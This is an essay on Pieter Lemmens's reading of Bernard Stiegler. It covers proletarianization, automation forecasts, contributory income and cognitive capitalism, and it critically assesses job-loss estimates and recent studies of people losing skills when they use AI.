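# Pieter Lemmens on automation, artificial intelligence and the end of work

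## Who Lemmens is and what he takes from Bernard Stiegler

Pieter Lemmens is a Dutch philosopher of technology who teaches philosophy and ethics at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Much of his work concerns the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), whom he has interviewed, translated and criticised. Stiegler's central claim about automation is that people lose knowledge when machines take over what they used to do, at work and elsewhere. Stiegler's vocabulary is difficult, but most of his ideas can be illustrated with everyday examples.

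Lemmens studied biology and philosophy in Nijmegen. The philosophy podcast Life From Plato's Cave described how he moved from biology, which treats the human being as an organism, to Martin Heidegger, who asked what it is to exist as a human being, and then to Stiegler, who looked to technology for the link between these two views of the human being. Lemmens received his doctorate in 2008 for the dissertation *Driven by Technology: The Human Condition and the Biotechnology Revolution*, whose last two chapters discuss Stiegler's work up to 2007. On 14 September 2010 he interviewed Stiegler in Paris, and the Dutch journal Krisis published the interview as *This System Does Not Produce Pleasure Anymore* (2011). He then translated *Philosopher par accident*, Stiegler's conversations with the philosopher Élie During, into Dutch as *Per toeval filosoferen* (2014).

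His writings relevant to automation begin with a Dutch essay on Stiegler's reading of Michel Foucault, *Van de biomacht van de staat naar de psychomacht van de markt* (2009), about a shift from the state's power over bodies to the market's power over minds. After the interview came a short introduction to Stiegler, *The Struggle for the Mind in Contemporary Capitalism* (2012). Lemmens (2014) applied Stiegler's theory to agriculture, and the translation of the same year includes a supplementary essay by Stiegler on generalized automation. The most useful piece is Lemmens's *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT* (2015), on digital networks and the "general intellect", the shared knowledge that Marx located in machinery and later Italian Marxists in workers' heads. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists articles on cognitive enhancement (2015), on whole-brain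 emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings into a computer (2016), and on digital technology in the ecological crisis (2024). Very little of this addresses AI by name, and no title in the directory's list, which runs to 2024, contains the term. The closest later item is a special issue on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, Technophany's *Lyotard and the 21st Century* (2025), which Lemmens edited with Yuk Hui and which appeared in August 2026; the journal's description mentions artificial intelligence among several themes. Readers must therefore mostly apply his arguments to present AI systems themselves. An essay in Electronic Book Review applies Stiegler's ideas, rather than Lemmens's, to AI, and discusses how people may lose knowledge through automation and whether an AI can have any.

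### Tools as a third memory

Animals that reproduce sexually have two kinds of memory: the genes of the species and the nervous system of the individual. What an individual learns dies with it, because experience does not enter the genes. Lemmens explains in a note to the interview that humans also have a third memory, made of tools and records. With a handwritten recipe, for example, a cook's grandchildren can still make her soup decades after her death.

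Stiegler calls putting experience into objects "exteriorization". It also changes the person who does it. Someone who chips a flint into shape stores a skill in the stone and also trains their hand and brain. Stiegler went further and told Lemmens that the human "is technics" and can no more be understood without tools than an ant can without its anthill. In the preface to his translation, Lemmens retells the Greek myth that Stiegler uses to make this point, in which Epimetheus hands out natural gifts to all the animals but forgets humans, so Prometheus steals technical skill from the gods to make up for it. The argument about automation depends only on the point about inheritance, which one can accept while doubting the stronger claim that humans have no nature of their own.

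If people and tools form each other, neither can be understood in isolation. Stiegler calls his theory of how they change together organology. He took the word from musicology, where it means the study of musical instruments and their social roles, as Dillet explains in *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur* (2017). Stiegler distinguishes three kinds of organ, which are bodily and mental organs (hands, eyes, brains), social organisations (families, schools, states) and technical objects. According to Lemmens, a change in the technical organs takes functions away from the others, which then acquire new ones. When people start driving cars, for example, they walk less and learn to judge speed and distance, governments introduce licences and compulsory insurance, and towns spread out, which makes it hard to live without a car.

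In the interview, Lemmens asked whether this makes technology dominant. Stiegler denied it, saying that there is no technological determinism, only a "technological condition", and that it is a mistake to look for a first cause among the three. But he also said that technics is "always in excess" of the society in which it appears. That answer still gives technology some priority, at least in timing, because new devices arrive first and laws, habits and schools then have to adapt.

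A machine can take over a skill only after someone has broken that skill into pieces. Stiegler borrows the linguist Sylvain Auroux's term "grammatization" for the process of breaking speech, gesture or thought into separate units that people and machines can copy. The alphabet did this to speech, factory machinery did it to the movements of craftsmen, and software does it to much else. A "like" button, for instance, reduces someone's reaction to a photograph to a unit that a company can store and count. Lemmens compares the arrival of digital networks with that of writing and of printing. Dillet treats grammatization as the wider process and a condition for the loss of knowledge, not as the loss itself.

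### Poison and medicine

Plato called writing a pharmakon, a Greek word that means both poison and medicine. Stiegler, following his teacher Jacques Derrida, extended the term to every technology. A family group chat, for example, keeps scattered relatives in touch but also interrupts dinner for those who live together.

Stiegler told Lemmens that a new technology is poisonous when it first appears, because it upsets the arrangements people live by, and becomes curative only after a society has built new practices around it. This order of events distinguishes his view from the familiar one that tools are neutral and everything depends on the user. In his preface to Stiegler, Lemmens calls it adoption when people appropriate an innovation and invent ways of living with it, and adaptation when they adjust, with the help of advertising, to whatever industry puts on the market.

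Lemmens remarks in the same preface that Stiegler is never entirely clear about what is to blame when adoption fails, but reads him as blaming the economic system more than the technology. The interview supports that reading. In it, Stiegler says that schools, churches and states once organised the reception of new techniques, and that governments from Margaret Thatcher's onwards left this to the market. He makes this very broad historical claim in a few sentences, without evidence that would separate the effect of markets from that of faster technical change.

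### Proletarianization

Proletarianization is Stiegler's term for the loss of knowledge that occurs when a skill passes into a machine or procedure and people no longer practise it. Dillet distinguishes three forms of it in Stiegler's work.

Producers lose know-how (*savoir-faire*). Stiegler takes this idea from Marx, who described how the worker's skill moves into the machine and leaves the worker to tend it. An operator in an industrial bakery who selects a programme on the oven does not need to know how good dough feels.

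Consumers lose the knowledge of how to live (*savoir-vivre*). In Lemmens's summary, twentieth-century companies replaced people's own ways of life with standardized "lifestyles" that they sold around the world. Dillet adds planned obsolescence to this account. When manufacturers build a phone to last two years, its owner has to keep adjusting to new models and never has time to settle into a way of using one.

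In generalized proletarianization, everyone, including experts, loses theoretical knowledge, the ability to explain and judge what they are doing. Stiegler's example is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted after the 2008 crash that he had not understood how the financial economy worked. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler ties a new stage of this process to the spread of the World Wide Web from 1993, as part of his larger thesis of an "automatic society" steered by algorithms. In his last years he also wrote about a decline in "noodiversity", the variety of ways of thinking.

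Dillet stresses that Stiegler uses "proletarianization" to mean a condition, not a class. The word misleads in English because it suggests poverty, but a rich fund manager who trades on a model she cannot follow is also proletarianized. Stiegler defines proletarians by their loss of knowledge, whereas Marx defines them by their lack of ownership of the means of production. A weaver who thoroughly understands her loom but owns nothing is therefore a proletarian for Marx but not for Stiegler.

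Ordinary deskilling is harder to distinguish from proletarianization. Sociologists speak of deskilling when a job comes to demand less skill. An engineer who drives a taxi has a job below her abilities but may still be a good engineer. Proletarianization is a change in people rather than in jobs, and it affects cooking, raising children and voting as well as paid work. Stiegler also thinks people lose more than a technique. They become particular individuals by practising something with others, a process he calls individuation, and Dillet notes that for Stiegler work and individuation are the same thing. On this view, a machine that does a task well can still leave its operator worse off.

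Stiegler does not always keep to this meaning. In the interview he says that proletarianization is "first of all the exteriorization of knowledge in technics" and that it began with humankind. Taken literally, the term would then cover the handwritten recipe and every tool ever made. Lemmens defines it more narrowly in his introduction to the interview. He calls proletarianization a constant *threat* to a being that puts its knowledge into objects. He says that people must also take that knowledge back in and make it their own, and the damage occurs where they stop doing so.

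### Writing and satellite navigation

Following Stiegler, Lemmens distinguishes cases by whether handing a skill to a tool produces autonomy or heteronomy (dependence on something outside oneself). If a technique frees time and people spend that time developing other abilities, they have gained by it.

Writing was the first case to cause an argument. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the god who invented writing that it will make people forgetful, since they will trust marks on a page and stop exercising their memories. Stiegler therefore calls Plato the first thinker of proletarianization. Yet Plato and the members of his school, the Academy, wrote books. Stiegler argues that Plato objected only to how the Sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric, used writing. They made the youth of Athens dependent on it, while the Academy used it to do philosophy. Stiegler admits that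 Plato never says so. He finds the same thought in Kant, who held that readers who let a book think for them remain minors.

This is a generous interpretation of Plato but a plausible account of writing. People who can write a poem down have less reason to memorize it, and some skill in reciting did disappear. But readers could now go over an argument line by line, find mistakes and answer an author they had never met. They could do that only if someone had taught them to read, which is why Stiegler considers schools so important.

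A reader can apply the test to satellite navigation, though the example is not Stiegler's. Suppose a driver moves to a new city and follows spoken directions to work for a year. She arrives on time every day, but when her phone fails one morning, she is lost. Each instruction was useless once she had made the turn, so she had nothing to study. Another newcomer looks at the map before setting out, chooses a route, and checks live traffic along the way. Within a few months he knows which bridge to avoid at eight o'clock, which a paper map could not have taught him. If this second newcomer had once depended on spoken directions himself, Stiegler would call the change deproletarianization, the recovery of knowledge through a different use or design of the same technology.

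The case is harder to judge if the woman who follows directions spends the drive learning Portuguese from recordings. She has lost her ability to find her way but gained a language, and by Stiegler's remark about free time she is better off. That seems right, since nobody can keep up every skill. But then one cannot tell whether the device destroys knowledge without knowing what its users do with the time, and there is no common measure for comparing Portuguese with a sense of direction.

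Dependence on a device also doesn't show that its users have been proletarianized, since Stiegler holds that pure autonomy does not exist, and a reader depends on books much as a driver depends on satellites. A better sign is whether users can still judge the result, for example by noticing that the directions lead the wrong way up a one-way street. It also matters whether anyone still has the skill and teaches it. If most drivers in a city follow instructions but some people still know the streets, much less has been lost than if nobody knows them. Only experiments can show how much navigation devices weaken people's sense of direction.

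Dillet, who is broadly sympathetic to Stiegler, makes a related complaint. He doubts that every case from Plato's Athens to the present can be a symptom of the same process, and points out that forgetting how to spell because of a word processor is nothing like Greenspan's failure to understand finance. He also fears that people who hear that everything is going wrong will do nothing. This is a good objection to Stiegler's widest claims. It does less harm to the concept when one applies it case by case, as with the two drivers, because then one has to say which knowledge has been lost, who used to have it and what they do now. Someone who forgets a spelling can look it up, but Greenspan had nowhere to look up how the credit markets of 2008 worked, and his mistake harmed far more people.

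## Automation, employment and the loss of knowledge

Stiegler made his case about automation most fully in *Automatic Society* (2016), first published in French in 2015. He argues that algorithms and robots will eliminate most waged jobs, and that an economy which pays people mainly through jobs will then have too few buyers. In his view, the same machines also take over the knowledge people need to change course. He therefore wants societies to pay people for developing knowledge in the time the machines save.

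### From lost jobs to lost knowledge

A machine can do a job once someone has turned the job's tasks into formal procedures. In an interview with the journalist Ariel Kyrou (2015), Stiegler says that scanning goods at a supermarket till, indexing legal documents and analysing medical symptoms are all about as easy to automate as driving a lorry. Factory machines once needed people, like Charlie Chaplin's character in *Modern Times*, to complete or adjust them. Stiegler thinks the new machines do not, and he expected waged jobs to become a minor part of the economy within twenty years, though not to disappear. In an earlier lecture, *Demain, le temps des automates et le temps de la désautomatisation*, he explains why the change could come suddenly. As more companies buy robots, robots become cheaper, and companies that had hesitated because of the cost or the threat of strikes then buy them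 too.

Wages also pay for most of what people buy. Stiegler credits Keynes and Roosevelt with a system in which workers received part of the gains from higher productivity and spent it on the goods industry produced. A carmaker that replaces half its workers can still sell cars to people who work elsewhere, but if every employer does the same, too few people can afford a car. Stiegler thinks that this system was already failing by 2008, because households had been borrowing to keep up their spending, and that subprime mortgages had hidden the problem.

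Falling wages alone do not prove this, though. The money the carmaker saves goes to its owners, who can spend or invest it, and governments can tax it and pay it out as pensions. Total spending falls only if the owners hold on to the money and nobody borrows it. Stiegler has a good case that a society with few jobs would need another way to share out income, but a weaker case that its economy would otherwise break down.

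His claim about knowledge, which covers workers, consumers and experts, is independent of this, but the two are connected because people who have lost a skill are easier to replace. In a 2019 interview with the French magazine Ballast, *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »*, he describes taxi drivers who follow satellite navigation as automata whom Uber can now replace with robots.

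Greenspan is Stiegler's main example of an expert affected by the loss of knowledge. In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, Stiegler (2018) cites Greenspan's testimony to a committee of the US Congress on 23 October 2008 as evidence of this loss. In Stiegler's view, economic knowledge had passed into machines, as the craftsman's skill had in Marx's time.

The example is weaker than he thinks. Greenspan told the committee that he had found a flaw in his belief that banks would protect their shareholders out of self-interest. People can hold a mistaken theory like that without computers. Stiegler is also careless about the facts. In a note to his essay on automatic society, he includes the decision not to rescue Lehman Brothers among the results of dogmas that Greenspan applied, but Greenspan had left the Federal Reserve more than two years before the bank failed. A better example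 would be a trader who relies on a pricing model that nobody at the bank can explain.

Losing knowledge matters so much to Stiegler because he thinks only people who have it can interrupt a routine and start something new, which he calls dis-automatization. For example, a nurse may see that a patient looks much worse than the monitor readings suggest and call a doctor, although the protocol doesn't require it. She can do this only because she knows things the protocol doesn't cover. Stiegler argues that software can analyse records of the past but cannot interpret them, since interpreting means choosing between possibilities that the records leave open. He was answering Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who had written in 2008 that large amounts of data made theory obsolete. Training a program on twenty years of rising house prices will not reveal why they rose, and somebody has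 to notice when the reasons no longer hold.

Stiegler went too far in saying that invention can never be delegated. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, so the ability to produce something new no longer separates people from machines. A more modest version of his claim is still plausible. People have to decide what they want from such a system and recognize when it is doing something else, and they cannot do either in a field that none of them understands.

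Lemmens repeats the claim about knowledge in his own introductions to Stiegler. But the job forecasts, the prediction that the economy will run out of buyers and the proposal for a new income are Stiegler's. Lemmens translated a book that contains an essay on generalized automation, but that alone does not show that he shares these views.

### Employment and work

Stiegler distinguishes work from employment, so he thinks it is wrong to speak of "the end of work", as Jeremy Rifkin, André Gorz and others had before him. Employment is doing a job for a wage, while work is activity through which people develop their knowledge and themselves, whether or not anyone pays them. His examples of work include an amateur footballer training for Sunday's match and his own habit of studying philosophy in the morning. An Amazon warehouse employee who follows instructions from a device is employed but hardly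 works in this sense. When Kyrou asked whether people would stop working, Stiegler replied that they would work all the time.

The distinction between work and employment is useful, but he draws it too sharply. A surgeon or a carpenter can learn a great deal in a waged job, and surgery would be difficult to practise outside one. Stiegler says that a few people still work, in his sense, in their jobs. If there are more of them than he thinks, automation could destroy work along with employment.

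Stiegler proposes to support work with a "contributory income", funded by the gains from automation. It is modelled on the French scheme for *intermittents du spectacle*, performers and technicians who move between short contracts. At the time of the interview with Kyrou, those who had done 507 hours of paid work in ten months could claim benefits between contracts. A sound engineer might spend those weeks learning to use new equipment and then use it on her next production. Stiegler wants to extend a similar right gradually to everyone, starting with the young. From the age of 18, people would receive an income while they studied or trained. It would be renewed only if they passed examinations or used their abilities in a project, for example with an association, a company or a public service.

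A basic income has no such conditions. Gorz came to favour an unconditional payment because he feared that any obligation would turn free activity into another commodity. Stiegler feared that companies would fill the free time with entertainment and shopping. He told Kyrou that this had already happened with France's 35-hour week, which he considered a failure because it encouraged consumption and did not change how people used their time. He offered no data, and some people surely used the extra hours to learn an instrument or look after their children.

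Stiegler's best example of how machines could help is Wikipedia. In the lecture on automata, he says it had about 50 employees and 800,000 regular contributors, and that software robots, or "bots", made their cooperation possible. The bots do repetitive tasks, so people can spend their time writing articles and arguing about sources. He also points out that France has paid parents family allowances since the 1930s, so there is a precedent for rewarding useful activity outside a job.

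Deciding what counts as a contribution is the hard part. The performers' scheme avoids the question by counting hours of paid work, so an official does not have to judge whether a play was good. But this works only because somebody employed the performers. If employment became marginal, that test would stop working, and someone would have to judge the contributions directly.

### The forecast in Le Soir

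The publisher's description of *Automatic Society* begins with a forecast from the Belgian newspaper Le Soir. On 19 July 2014 the paper reported that 43 to 50 per cent of jobs in France, Belgium, Britain, Italy, Poland and the United States could disappear over the following ten to fifteen years. A French description of *La société automatique*, the original edition, mentions American, British and Belgian estimates. The Belgian estimate probably came from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Local's *Robots could take half of jobs in Denmark* (2014), published on 24 July, says that Bruegel's study had come out the week before. However, Bruegel put both Italy and Poland at 56 per cent, above Le Soir's range.

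Bruegel explains in *The computerisation of European jobs* that it took its figures for the risk to each occupation from a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford and applied them to European employment. Frey and Osborne had rated 702 occupations by how much they depended on three abilities that computers lacked: creativity, social intelligence, and perceiving and handling objects. They put the risk of computerization at 99 per cent for telemarketers and 0.28 per cent for recreational therapists, and estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. The apparent agreement between researchers in three countries may therefore rest mostly on this one Oxford paper about the United States.

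Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might become able to do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Unlike Le Soir, they did not predict how many jobs would disappear. When some of a job's tasks are automated, the job may change instead of disappearing. A secretary who no longer has to type letters, for example, may organize conferences. Stiegler knew the difference between a job being automatable and a job disappearing, since in the Ballast interview he first says that 47 per cent of North American jobs are tending to disappear, then corrects himself and says that they are automatable. He also wrongly attributes the figure to MIT.

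Other methods gave much lower estimates. IWEPS (2018), the statistics institute of Wallonia in Belgium, critically adapted Frey and Osborne's approach and estimated that machines threatened at most 11 per cent of Walloon jobs. Stiegler replied to such figures that even ten per cent more unemployment would be unbearable. *Réinventer le travail sans emploi* (2017), an article in the French journal Multitudes, adds that partial automation also removes jobs. If ten people with the same duties lose 30 per cent of their tasks, the employer will reorganize the work around seven. This is a fair objection to counting only jobs that vanish entirely, but it assumes that the employer has no more work to do than before. If automation makes the service cheaper and attracts more customers, all ten may keep their jobs.

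By late 2026, more than twelve years into Le Soir's period, nothing of this size had happened in the United States. Unemployment there was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The rate leaves out people who have given up looking for a job, but there would have to be tens of millions of them for the forecast to be right.

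There are more worrying signs in office jobs. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think that employers held back from hiring rather than dismissing staff, and name AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring just after the pandemic could also explain some of the gap, and its size depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be about one per cent of American jobs. Le Soir's longer deadline runs until 2029 and AI is improving quickly, so large losses could still come, but Stiegler was wrong to treat them as certain.

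### Do people who use AI lose skills?

Recent studies give more support to Stiegler's claim about knowledge. The closest to a direct test is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four clinics in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

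A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to receive the software, and the clinics carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired doctors or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. The study also cannot show whether doctors forgot how to spot growths or became less attentive, or whether a few weeks without the software would restore the old rate.

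In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on an examination that all the pupils later took unaided. Pupils with the hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, and did about as well as them in the examination.

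This fits Stiegler's view that the same technology can do harm or good depending on how people design and use it. It is less clearly evidence of lost knowledge, because the pupils failed to learn something new, whereas the Polish doctors apparently got worse at something they could already do. The experiment covered a few lessons and did not measure whether the pupils caught up later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar result among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those with the assistant had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well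 in the quiz, but they had chosen to use it that way and may already have been keener to learn. The study was small and the task took about an hour, so it cannot show what happens over a career, or to experienced programmers who already know their tools.

All three studies test particular skills. They do not show that people are losing knowledge in general, or that society will know less if some skills decline and others improve. Stiegler's claim is believable for people who hand over a task completely and never practise it, but much less believable as a claim about everyone who uses automation.

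### Objections from Manche and Spencer

Solange Manche, in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, criticises Stiegler's economics most thoroughly. She argues that he inherited his belief in mass technological unemployment from Gorz and the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang, who read Marx's passage on machines separately from his account of profit in *Capital*. On that reading, technical progress alone brings wage labour towards its end. Manche thinks it also matters whether buying the machines is profitable. A farmer will not buy a robot that can pick strawberries if seasonal workers are cheaper.

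Manche adds that automation has often increased employment, because lower prices bring more customers. General Motors installed its first industrial robot in 1961, and the car industry went on to employ more people. She attributes the rise in French unemployment in the 1970s mainly to international competition. These are good reasons to doubt that job losses are inevitable, but past robots are a weak guide to systems that can do many kinds of office work. She also thought it very unlikely that self-driving vehicles would arrive in our lifetimes, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Stiegler made the opposite mistake in 2015, when he told Kyrou that there would be no taxi drivers left within a few years.

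The best reply to Manche is that Stiegler can give up the forecast and keep much of his argument. The doctors in Poland still have their jobs, but if they have become worse at finding growths, that is a harm employment figures do not measure. Manche partly accepts this, saying that Stiegler's main concern is the conditions in which people can develop and that his philosophy should not be dismissed because of its economics. But without large job losses there is less free time to share out, and the contributory income becomes less urgent and harder to pay for.

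Manche's political objection is harder to answer. She calls Stiegler's politics technocratic because it relies on experts and companies to reorganize society and leaves ownership unchanged. Her example is Plaine Commune, a poor district north of Paris, where he and his colleagues planned a ten-year trial of the contributory economy. The telecoms company Orange and the software company Dassault Systèmes helped finance research there, and she argues that the project mostly trained residents in the skills employers wanted. She also asks what would happen to people who cannot keep reinventing themselves. Stiegler supported an unconditional minimum for them, but they would presumably have less than everyone else.

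In his defence, Stiegler told Kyrou that local groups should make their own rules by deliberation, and that he expected some of the trials to fail. He also wanted to negotiate with business because he no longer believed that the proletariat would overthrow capitalism. One can agree with him about that and still object that his proposal doesn't guarantee that residents, rather than researchers and sponsors, would decide which activities deserve an income.

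Douglas Spencer, in *Proletarianisation isn't working* (2018), is more sympathetic. He approves of Stiegler's search for a remedy in automation itself, but complains that *Automatic Society* does not explain how people would get from employment to work. He also asks what workers should do in the meantime if they are not to fight over pay and conditions. He mentions McDonald's, where workers were campaigning for 15 dollars an hour and a company executive warned that higher pay would lead to more automation. Telling these workers that employment is ending anyway would not help them much.

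Stiegler does have a partial answer. The Plaine Commune trial and the plan to begin with young people are at least first steps, and in the lecture on automata he says that people should fight to delay the harmful effects of automation for as long as possible and necessary. But he also says that trying to prevent automation is futile, and he accuses the left of refusing to face it. He could have made more of ordinary bargaining. For example, a nurses' union that wins regular practice without diagnostic software protects its members' knowledge as well as their jobs.

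## Cognitive capitalism and the disempowerment of knowledge workers

In *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT* (online 2015, print 2017), Lemmens argues that digital networks currently weaken programmers, designers and researchers, but that these workers could use the same networks to regain control. They seem hard for employers to do without, and so well placed to bargain, because they carry much of what they need for their work in their heads. Lemmens disagrees with some Marxists who expected them to become more and more independent.

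These Marxists belong to post-autonomism, an Italian current that includes Antonio Negri, Paolo Virno, Maurizio Lazzarato and Franco Berardi. Lemmens describes the present economy using Yann Moulier-Boutang's term "cognitive capitalism", meaning capitalism that profits mainly from knowledge, attention and invention rather than muscle power. Moulier-Boutang compares people online to bees, which make honey but do far more good by pollinating plants along the way. For example, someone who reviews a restaurant for her friends also improves a map on which a company sells advertising.

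### From Marx's machines to Negri's brains

Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, in a passage about factory machinery. In a power loom, for example, engineers combined much of what weavers knew with some mechanics that weavers did not know. The weaver now works at a machine that contains much of her trade's knowledge but belongs to the mill owner. Marx calls such equipment fixed capital. Every improvement to it makes her employer less dependent on her, so rising productivity amounts to "labor's own debilitation".

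Negri, by contrast, argues that fixed capital now sits in workers' brains, that labour is gaining independence from capital, and that this breaks with proletarianization. For example, a web designer's most important equipment is her knowledge of code, her taste and her way of dealing with clients. When she resigns, she takes all of it with her, as the weaver could not do with the loom. Negri and the American theorist Michael Hardt also point out that people on digital networks can organize their own cooperation without a manager. They see this as a model for a democracy in which people govern themselves, though they acknowledge that networks also give employers new means of control.

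The argument works better for one designer than for designers in general. A designer whom few others could replace can threaten to leave, but her skills give her no power over the platform where clients find her.

### Endless information and limited attention

Berardi argues that the same kind of work exhausts people. Information on the networks, which he calls "cyberspace", grows without limit, but the time a mind has to take it in, which he calls "cybertime", does not. A project manager who receives 150 messages a day would need seven and a half hours to give each one three minutes, so she skims, answers by reflex and checks her phone at dinner. Berardi blames the gap between cyberspace and cybertime for depression, panic and attention disorders.

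Berardi also thinks it keeps workers apart. People who spend their days on short, interrupted tasks have little time to find out that others share their troubles, and without solidarity they cannot resist. He agrees with Hardt and Negri that workers' combined abilities are potentially boundless, but says they have no awareness of themselves as a group. He thinks ordinary political struggle would only tire them further. He recommends something closer to therapy, in which people care less about competition and more about friendship and community, and at one point even "radical passivity".

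Lemmens takes the medical claims from Berardi's theoretical books and adds no clinical evidence. Long hours, insecure contracts and low pay could cause much of the same distress. Separating their effects from those of online work would require comparing workers who have similar conditions but do different amounts of work online. The point about time is easier to accept because it follows from simple arithmetic.

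### Changing the networks from within

Lemmens sides with Berardi and Stiegler against Hardt and Negri about the present situation. He grants that networks let people cooperate, but thinks companies have so far mostly controlled the cooperation and kept the proceeds. Following Stiegler, he thinks automation is moving mental work out of people's heads and into the networks, and he rejects the view that knowledge is moving the other way, from machines into heads. For instance, a recruiter who used to judge applications herself may now work down a list that software has ranked. Stiegler calls the collective result "systemic stupidity".

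Lemmens criticizes Berardi for offering no way to change the technology. Berardi recommends withdrawal, although politics now takes place largely on digital networks. Lemmens suggests that Berardi overlooks the possibility of changing these networks because he has no theory of how people and technologies shape each other. Stiegler has such a theory, and because he regards the networks as a pharmakon, both poison and remedy, he thinks people can also put them to good use.

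Lemmens names four features that make digital networks better suited to this than radio or television. People can use them at different times, as they do with podcasts. They can add tags and notes to what they find. The networks handle every kind of record, from texts to genetic sequences, and users can send as well as receive. Stiegler hopes such features will produce an "associated" milieu, one that its users help to shape. Lemmens lists free software, peer-to-peer projects, Wikipedia, WikiLeaks and the hacker collective Anonymous as first steps towards it.

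But Facebook also has all four features. Its users post, tag, comment and share pictures whenever they like, yet Lemmens mentions it as a network that isolates people. It differs from Wikipedia in who owns it, who writes its rules and how it makes money.

That supports Lemmens's next criticism, that Stiegler has no analysis of class. Stiegler expected governments and public institutions to help build an alternative to consumerism. Lemmens calls such hopes "more than a bit naive" because he believes that capital and the state are waging a class war against workers. He argues that change has to come from below, or "more realistically" from the dissident and least proletarianized part of the population.

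Lemmens is too quick to dismiss public institutions. CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, developed the World Wide Web and in 1993 let everyone use it for free. Without that, Wikipedia would not exist. It is also unclear why the least proletarianized should lead a revolt. In 2015 they would have included well-paid software engineers, who knew best how to redesign the networks but had less reason than most to want a different economy.

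Lemmens ends with a series of questions about how workers and citizens could take over or redesign digital technologies. He asks how they could do so in order to:

- slow down life online and offline, and make time for reflection and criticism;
- restore abilities that knowledge workers have lost;
- encourage solidarity instead of isolating people;
- change the algorithms behind the technical and financial routines that serve capital;
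- support deep attention and care for oneself and others;
- reconnect people with the society they belong to but hardly experience any more.

Lemmens answers none of these questions, and says he has no space for the analysis of class they require. He does not examine any particular group of workers or say which features of a program they should change first. The question about speed shows how much he leaves out. An office could set its email to arrive twice a day, which would give the project manager her mornings back. But if a competing firm replies within minutes, the slower one may lose its clients, and then its staff will want the old settings again. Firms would have to slow down together, and the usual ways to arrange that are a law, which needs the state, or an industry-wide agreement between unions and employers.

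### The exchange with Milberry and Verbeek

The journal *Foundations of Science* published two commentaries with the article. In *The art of collectively loving well in the Digital Age*, Kate Milberry finds the idea of the pharmakon inadequate for diagnosing what ails workers. She argues that capitalist social relations are built into technology, so people have to change those relations before they can change the technical foundation of their lives. She says they can do this only through an ethic of care, or love.

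According to Lemmens, Milberry also defended the general intellect as a better explanation than he had allowed. Lemmens replies in *Love and Realism* (2015) that shared knowledge does not automatically make workers more powerful, because networks currently do far more harm than good. He cites Nicholas Carr, Eli Pariser, Jonathan Crary and several other critics of digital culture. Most of the works he cites are argumentative books for general readers. They give good reasons for concern but do not measure whether knowledge workers have lost power over their employers.

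Hardt and Negri themselves offer Lemmens stronger support. By 2012 they were writing that Facebook and Twitter were useful but that nothing could replace people being together in one place. The political theorist Jodi Dean, who took part in the Occupy protests, likewise attributed their success to crowds gathering outdoors. But protesters may have learned online where to gather, so neither account shows that social networks weakened them.

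Lemmens answers Milberry on love by arguing that networks damage people's capacity for it, and that a Marxist should first ask what conditions produce or destroy it. The reply is fair, but it creates a difficulty for his own proposal. If the networks have worn down people's attention and their attachment to one another, those people will find it hard to organize and redesign the networks.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek wrote the second commentary, *The Struggle for Technology* (2015). He objects that Lemmens applies pre-digital psychoanalytic and Marxist ideas to "technology" in general and studies no actual device. He grants that information technologies threaten concentration and independence, but says that people increasingly notice this and respond creatively. His examples of new political awareness are the "Facebook revolutions" in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, though he warns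 against overestimating what social media contributed. He does not study these cases closely either, and mistakenly places the protests on Cairo's Tahrir Square in Turkey.

Verbeek also complains that one cannot always tell Lemmens's views from those of the writers he cites. He is right, and he confuses the two himself when he lists the idea that fixed capital resides in workers' nervous systems among Lemmens's "firm claims". That idea is Negri's, and Lemmens reports it in order to dispute what Negri infers from it.

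Lemmens replies to the charge of abstraction that he did describe the general characteristics of digital networks, and that it is unrealistic to study devices without the economy that produces them. The first point is weak, since those characteristics do not distinguish Facebook from Wikipedia. The second is better. Only a close study of the kind Verbeek wants could have shown that the chatbot with prepared hints served the Turkish pupils better than the ordinary one, but studying pupils will not explain which version a company decides to sell, because that depends partly on what schools and parents will pay for.

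Verbeek also objects that Lemmens sees technologies as mere vehicles of capitalism and calls on people to fight them, as though humans and technology were separate. Lemmens says he wants to fight capitalism *with* technology. He also denies that his approach is dialectical, because in Hegel and Marx a later stage overcomes the conflict. Stiegler thinks the harmful side of a technology never disappears, so people have to keep treating it.

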